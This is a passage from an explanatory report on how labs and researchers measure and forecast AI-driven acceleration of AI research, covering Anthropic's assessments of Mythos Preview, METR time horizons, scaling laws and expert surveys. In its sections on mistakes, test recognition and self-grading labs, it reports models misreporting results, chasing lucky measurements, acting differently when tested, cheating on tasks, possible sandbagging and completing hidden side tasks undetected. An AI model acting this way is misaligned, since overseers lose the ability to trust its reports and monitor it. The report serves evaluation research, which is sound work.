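Suppose *a* is 0.1, an easy benchmark has difficulty 140 and a hard one has difficulty 160. A model that scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark has a capability of about 150, and another that scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark has a capability of about 170. The second model is therefore about 20 points ahead, even though the two never took the same test. In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. This works only if enough models have taken the same benchmarks to place the rest on the same scale.

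Anthropic adapted an index of this kind built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted only its own models that set a new high, split the timeline at a chosen *breakpoint*, and fitted a straight line to each part. The *slope ratio* is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores have been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint.

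Anthropic tried placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rises from about 16 points a year to about 67.

A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, and each scores 3 points higher than the one before, except the newest, which scores 9 points higher. Before the newest model, scores rose by 1.5 points a month.

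| Where the later period starts | Gain in the later period | Pace per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model before the newest | 9 points in 2 months | 4.5 | 3 |
| Two models before | 12 points in 4 months | 3 | 2 |
| Three models before | 15 points in 6 months | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A single large jump produces all three ratios. The data cannot show whether the lab has permanently sped up or has had one unusually good model, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. So a lab should choose its breakpoint before it sees the newest model's scores, or wait for several more models.

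Saturation weakens this measure too, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its place on the scale uncertain. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. To check the method, it removed groups of benchmarks and models and recalculated the ratio. It also recalculated the scale as of each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

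### Why a ratio above 2 did not count

Even a confirmed doubling in the slope would not by itself have crossed Anthropic's threshold, which covers only acceleration caused by AI doing research. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the jump.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models available at the time had given no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research is sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but readers of the card must rely on the company's account. The interviews also share the weakness METR found in the survey, because they depend on people judging how much AI helped them.

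Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, which only older models could have assisted. This is correct, but it also means the slope cannot rule out that Mythos Preview speeds up research. If the model doubled the pace of research, the effect would show up only in the scores of its successors.

Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company calculated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

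Those figures imply a rough size for the effect. Suppose that making researchers *U* times as productive multiplies the pace of progress by

*U<sup>ε</sup>*

where *ε* is a fixed number that measures how much extra research output helps. If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double the pace, *ε* is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. But if *ε* were 0.5, the same fourfold uplift would double the pace and meet the threshold. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of *ε*, and the card does not give one. An assessor who uses this argument should publish the estimate and its range.

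Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that this exercise was biased because it checked only claims of success, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

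Together, these reasons make it likely that people caused most of the jump, but they are much weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview would affect the pace of research after April.

### The responsible officer's judgment

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on its staff's experience of using Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under its policy, reached this view by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for this view, because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

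To give outsiders some idea, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes:

- In one session the model wrote a long technical tutorial. The user kept finding errors, even after asking twice for a fact-check, and one of them was a function that the model had invented. It also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.
- A user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two messages in a row from the same person. The model gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other. It sent a test message, which settled the question at once, only when the user told it to.
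- After finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as its new best result.

All three show disregard for whether a result is true, which is a serious weakness in a researcher. But Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems, so they show that such failures happen, but not how often. Human researchers also chase lucky results, so a stronger comparison would randomly sample research tasks, assign some to the model and the rest to people, and have judges grade the work without knowing who did it.

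An outside test supported the same conclusion. Testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution required five key insights. The model found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They also saw the model judge its own ideas poorly, test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. Lack of time limited the model's performance, so its true ability may be higher. However, the problem was unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave quick feedback.

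The officer's judgment covers whether the model could replace researchers, but not whether it could double the pace of progress without replacing them. METR had criticised the February report for missing this possibility, which could arise if AI did all the research while people only chose the direction.

Anthropic called that possibility unlikely in April. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI that a doubling would take either a model able to replace many senior researchers or one with extreme skill in a few core areas. It expected staff to readily notice such extreme skill. That expectation now looks wrong, since the company admitted to investors in November that it had noticed a dramatic acceleration only afterwards.

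### From April to November 2026

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up AI development. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, since code can be long, unnecessary or wrong, but an eightfold increase still suggests that AI is speeding up the company's work.

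Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) found the model about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on August 14, covered events up to July 15. The company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed. Webull reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests. The company now rated the risk from automated research as low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than any the company had released.

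The August report also included a new test, CoBench, described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The test measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff solved in their own work. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
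| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for replacing research staff | 85% |

CoBench is closer to real research than the older tasks, and it is far from saturated. But Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores understate how many of the company's past problems these models could diagnose. This filter puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage against the other models, yet Mythos 5 scored even lower, so either Mythos 5 was no better at this work or the test is noisy.

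The August evidence on Model 2 was also mixed. The model was 8 points ahead of Mythos Preview on CoBench, but only 1.5 points ahead of the other models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the model's abilities, because Anthropic may have built the model for internal work without giving it a broad range of general skills. If he is right, a general index is the wrong measure for a specialised research model, and a lab that relies on such an index could miss the model that matters most for automated research.

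Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on September 1. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, for the same reasons it gave for Mythos 5. It saw no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI, and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR's test results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

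Ten weeks later, on November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Both verdicts can be right, because the declaration also took future models into account, whereas the September card covered only one existing model. The pace may also have changed quickly in the autumn. But the company's admission to investors suggests that its measurements lagged behind events. The April card had given reason to expect this lag, since it explained that the slope ratio measures past progress. Even METR's estimate that month was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled.

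A lab that waits for a confirmed doubling will probably recognise it late. It could instead track quantities that change earlier. METR suggests the efficiency of the lab's algorithms and its spending on each research input.

### Work without an answer key

An automatic test needs an answer that a computer can check, and much of research has none. Examples include deciding which question is worth asking, noticing that a surprising result is a mistake, and giving up on an idea at the right time. The staff survey, the officer's examples and the outside test all found Mythos Preview weakest at this kind of work. CoBench does not fill this gap either, because somebody had already chosen and solved each problem.

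For the same reason, high test scores make a model look closer to replacing researchers than it is. They may be a better guide to how much the model speeds researchers up, since much of the daily work at a lab is well-defined tasks. A lab that dismisses both concerns because the model lacks judgment will underestimate the speedup.

A lab could directly measure how much AI speeds up its work by choosing some projects at random, having people do those with older AI tools or none, and comparing how long they take with the other projects. This would avoid relying on what people believe about their own productivity. But it would slow down the chosen projects, and a lab in a race with others may not accept the delay.

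### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had considered, without saying so, whether it was being tested. This was most common in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those in which a model might resist shutdown.

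In an experiment described in the August Risk Report, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. Mowshowitz reports that this model cheated often on an impossible coding task, but significantly less when the task looked like a test for cheating. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that passing the test meant not cheating.

These findings concern behaviour more than ability. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would make rule-out tests less reliable, because labs are reassured by low scores. It does not cast doubt on Mythos Preview's saturated results, since sandbagging cannot produce a high score.

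Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. One precaution is to compare a model's test scores with its performance in ordinary work, since a model that hides an ability in tests would have to hide it in ordinary work too to avoid being caught.

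### Labs that grade themselves

Anthropic designed most of the tests for Mythos Preview, chose whom to survey, selected the breakpoints and interviewed its own researchers. An Anthropic officer then decided what the evidence showed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave the final judgment to their own people. A lab has a lot to lose from declaring a threshold crossed, and when the evidence is this ambiguous, it can conclude either way.

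Anthropic published much evidence against its verdict, including slope ratios above 2 and survey answers that contradicted it, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the evidence. Some of the evidence exists only inside the lab, because nobody else had used the model every day for weeks. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its limited release, and Anthropic took their findings into account.

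Outside checks have been limited, however. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could redact sensitive material and veto publication of the whole review. METR says Anthropic made no redactions, and it wants future agreements to drop the general veto. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

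Safeguards on a public model can hide its abilities from the researchers evaluating it. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some of their questions and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. Outside assessors therefore need access to a version without these safeguards.

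Outside assessors also need the individual survey answers, benchmark data and interview notes behind the lab's verdict. If they record their own conclusion before seeing the lab's, readers can tell whether someone without a stake in the answer reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence.

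## Forecasting from measured trends

A lab that has measured how far its models fall short of a threshold can predict either what its next model will be able to do, given the computing power and data that will go into it, or when some model will cross the threshold. A lab may be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it could know exactly how capable a model trained with ten times the computing power would be, but not when it will have that much.

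### What computing power predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts the loss before training starts. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

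*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly 6*ND* computing operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for this model, and 1.86 with ten times the computing power, split evenly between a larger model and more text. Other researchers have since disputed the constants, but the general method works well. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 in 2023 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

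Labs can't tell from the loss whether a model has a particular dangerous skill, such as finding security holes. When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very few tokens depend on any one dangerous skill. Labs also train models further after this first stage and give them tools, and the formula covers neither.

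### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger ones. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, tests will not reveal them early enough for a lab to prepare.

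Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, scores 3 percent. At 90 percent per digit it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

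All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every sudden jump in capability. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain point, even when scores gave partial credit. A jump that does come from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because an attack program with one wrong line may not run. The practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is to record partial progress during testing, then work out separately how much of it a complete attack would need.

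### Predicting agents and rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of agents, models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own. They predicted a model's general ability from its release date or computing power, then used that to predict its benchmark score. They expected the best agents to solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the start of 2026. The best model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, solved about 81 percent, so it failed almost one and a half times as often as they had predicted.

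Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of missing it, yet it would happen about 10,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated each test request's probability of triggering the behaviour, including for requests that had not triggered it. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added requests, so they could extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more requests than they had tested. Individual forecasts could still be off by a factor of ten or more, and the method assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of things as the testers did. It also needs a finished model, so it can help a lab decide whether to release a model but not forecast the behaviour of one it has yet to train.

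### How METR measures a time horizon

For dates, most forecasters start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it after finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years of experience, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.
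2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, with six attempts at each.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50 percent.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a trend, which gives the *doubling time*, the time it takes for the horizon to double.

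The curve in step 4 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed another third. The human times are for people new to the project, who need longer than employees familiar with it.

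### The doubling time has shortened

METR's original estimate was a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates are mostly shorter.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's fit as of October 2026, models since 2023 | 129 days |
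| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025, hacking tasks | about 8 months |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the October figure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The UK institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured a longer doubling time, but on different tasks, so its result does not contradict METR's.

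The choice of tasks affects the trend even within METR's own work. The January update enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated a smaller group of models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models now scored lower and newer ones higher. The trend also depends on how difficulty rises with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI a 30-minute task is barely harder than a 2-minute one, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. The best models were in that range in 2023 and 2024, so trends that start there may exaggerate the pace.

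Recent growth is fast even without those years. METR estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A forecaster who extrapolated from Sonnet 3.7 using the seven-month doubling time would have predicted only 3.3 hours by February 2026, and 12 hours about a year after that.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted the rest. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump when they arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure,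 which lets models submit code only five times and gives them no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Labs can use such checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked.

Nobody could have predicted that break from the earlier trend line. Google DeepMind's assumption of continuous progress allows for it, because labs were changing what they put into training, but a forecast based only on dates does not. Anthropic's slope ratio detects a break only after it has happened.

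Forecasters who expected a break from the trend have not always done better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that larger training runs would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. A later forecast erred in the other direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had reached half of the predicted 24 hours in February. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that spring was at least 16 hours.

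### A worked extrapolation

If a model's horizon is *h* and the threshold is *H*, the number of doublings between them is log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*h*). The waiting time is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, though its true horizon may be longer. From that starting point, a work-month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away.

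Requiring a higher success rate delays both targets. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 5.5. METR says the two trends are very similar, so the ratio should stay roughly constant as models improve. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent would then add about 2.5 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 5.5) to each forecast.

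| Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| Work-month, 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 41 months (September 2029) |
| Work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Work-year, 80% success | 9.4 | 38 months (June 2029) | 66 months (October 2031) |

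METR's fitted doubling time of 129 days, or 4.2 months, gives dates close to those in the four-month column. Many jobs need more than 80 percent reliability. On GPT-5's curve, the horizon for 99 percent success would be about 30 seconds. Even if that horizon doubled every four months, it would take almost four years from now to reach one work-month. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

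Mythos Preview's 16 hours is a lower limit. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, has a point estimate of 12.0 hours, and Cotra gives its confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table starts from a work-month at 50 percent success and four-month doublings, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Start from Opus 4.6 at 12.0 hours | Almost none |
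| Start from Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | 4 months later |
| Start from Opus 4.6 at 66 hours | 10 months earlier |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 10 months later |
| 80% success | 10 months later |
| A work-year instead of a work-month | 14 months later |

Here, the forecast date depends most on the choice of target, which is a decision about risk that measurement cannot settle. For distant targets, the doubling time has the largest effect, because any error in it is repeated with every doubling. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the forecast date by 10 months for month-long tasks at 50 percent success, and by 28 months for year-long tasks at 80 percent success.

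Forecasts are not very sensitive to the starting value, despite its wide range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth on the trend.

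### Too few long tasks

METR can fit its curve only if a model fails some tasks, and the best models now fail very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Metavert also reports that METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate, so cheating inflates scores on the long tasks, where data are scarcest.

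By December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview, the best model would reach 64 hours if the doubling time is four months and 35 hours if it is seven. The two doubling times give very different dates for reaching a work-year, but the forecast is hard to check because both 64 and 35 hours are far above what the test can measure.

Longer tasks would help, but timing two experts on each of 50 work-month tasks would take 16,700 hours, more than eight years of one person's work, and models might pass the tasks soon afterwards. Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks.

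### Clean tests and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, which is true of few jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks is to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

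In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November edition, OpenAI measured where agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They also failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. If 46 percent is typical, the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's real work is around two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model released seven months earlier.

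The gap is wider at stricter success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80 percent horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those inferred from the same models' benchmark scores, and found that the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would delay a work-month horizon at 80 percent success from March 2028 to late 2029 with four-month doublings, and from September 2029 to August 2032 with seven-month doublings. This effect is larger than that of any change in the table above. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that is right, even these dates are too early.

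Naam's ratios are probably too high as a measure of ability. They compare real results with inferred horizons, not with METR's measurements of the same models. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If 15 percent of a lab's tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. An employee who knows the project also finishes faster than METR's newcomers, so the same work counts as a shorter task when the employee's time is the measure. But these effects would have to account for a very large factor. A lab that wants to know when AI will replace its researchers should start from its own researchers' tasks.

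### Limits on computing power

The trend could also slow down. Labs could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total budget. Anthropic mentions shortages of chips, electricity and grid connections as possible limits, along with the chance that more computing power does not produce good research judgment. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the curves it measures has started to flatten, but that is weak evidence about shortages that have not yet begun.

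A slowdown would affect distant targets most. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for a year and every eight months after that. The horizon at 50 percent success then reaches a work-month after 15 months instead of 14, and a work-year after 44 months instead of 28. A slowdown that starts in a year therefore gives a lab almost no extra time before a near threshold.

### Feedback from AI research

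AI that speeds up AI research would bring the forecast dates forward. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic to AI, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. The naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

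The effect of compounding is easy to calculate. Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each one after it takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *r<sup>n</sup>*) / (1 − *r*)

months. With *T* = 4 and *r* = 0.9, the work-month arrives after 12 months instead of 14, and the work-year after 21 instead of 28. Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 40 months, which only shows that something else would have to limit progress first. It also shows how little a short record can settle. After three doublings, the accelerating trend is only about a month ahead of the steady one, and a single early or late release could hide the difference. METR found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted its data better than a curve that shoots up to infinity, but Epoch's later tests found several accelerating curves that did nearly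 as well as its best fit. Scenario models of AI progress try to estimate the feedback directly.

### No horizon equals AGI

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not give a date for AGI, because there is no agreed task length that would count. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR's description of AGI includes difficult projects that last months. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at the faster pace, so models could complete a work-month of programming long before they could complete a day of some other job.

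*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so a straight line on a chart need not mean steady progress in what people care about. Fithian's result for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes is an example.

A lab can avoid part of this problem by deriving the target from a threat model. The target is then the time a skilled person would need for the hardest part of the harmful work that cannot be divided up. This time is sometimes short. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of a model could share them. Searching a thousand programs for security holes may be work of that kind, and a model could do it at dangerous scale years before its horizon reaches a work-year.

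## Forecasting from expert judgment and models of AI progress

A trend line can give the date when models will pass a particular test. To turn that into a date for AGI-level capabilities, assessors have to judge how much the test leaves out and how much AI will speed up its own development. They can draw on expert surveys, explicit models of AI progress and public statements by labs.

### Surveys of AI researchers

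In the best-known survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would reach various milestones. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment calls.

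Two almost identical questions asked when machines would be able to do work better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that the occupation milestone also requires economic deployment. Most of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording.

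The same two medians had been 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Surveys like this are good evidence that researchers' expected dates have moved earlier, but an assessor should not base a schedule on either median.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Many of the questions concern the next year or two, so the institute can check the answers, which is an advantage over a one-off survey.

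Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

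The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80 percent chance in this forecast. Multiplying by that 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

Panellists were also predicting a vote, which can differ from predicting AI progress. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23 percent, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute corrected its wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

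The panel's near-term forecasts cast doubt on its long-term ones. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. Even if the experts meant January 2030, that is one doubling every 18 months, whereas METR has measured doubling times of about four to seven months. Experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

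An assessor who uses only the median forecast also ignores each expert's own uncertainty and the large disagreements between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts.

### From automated coding to AGI

Forecasters use scenario models to try to explain why AI progress would speed up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over all of a leading lab's coding early in 2027, the automated coders speed up research, and the lab has superintelligence by the end of the year.

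The year 2027 was the *AI 2027* team's most likely single year, though many readers took it as their central forecast. If 2027 had a 20 percent chance and every other year had less, the odds against 2027 would still be four to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028, and other team members' medians as later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

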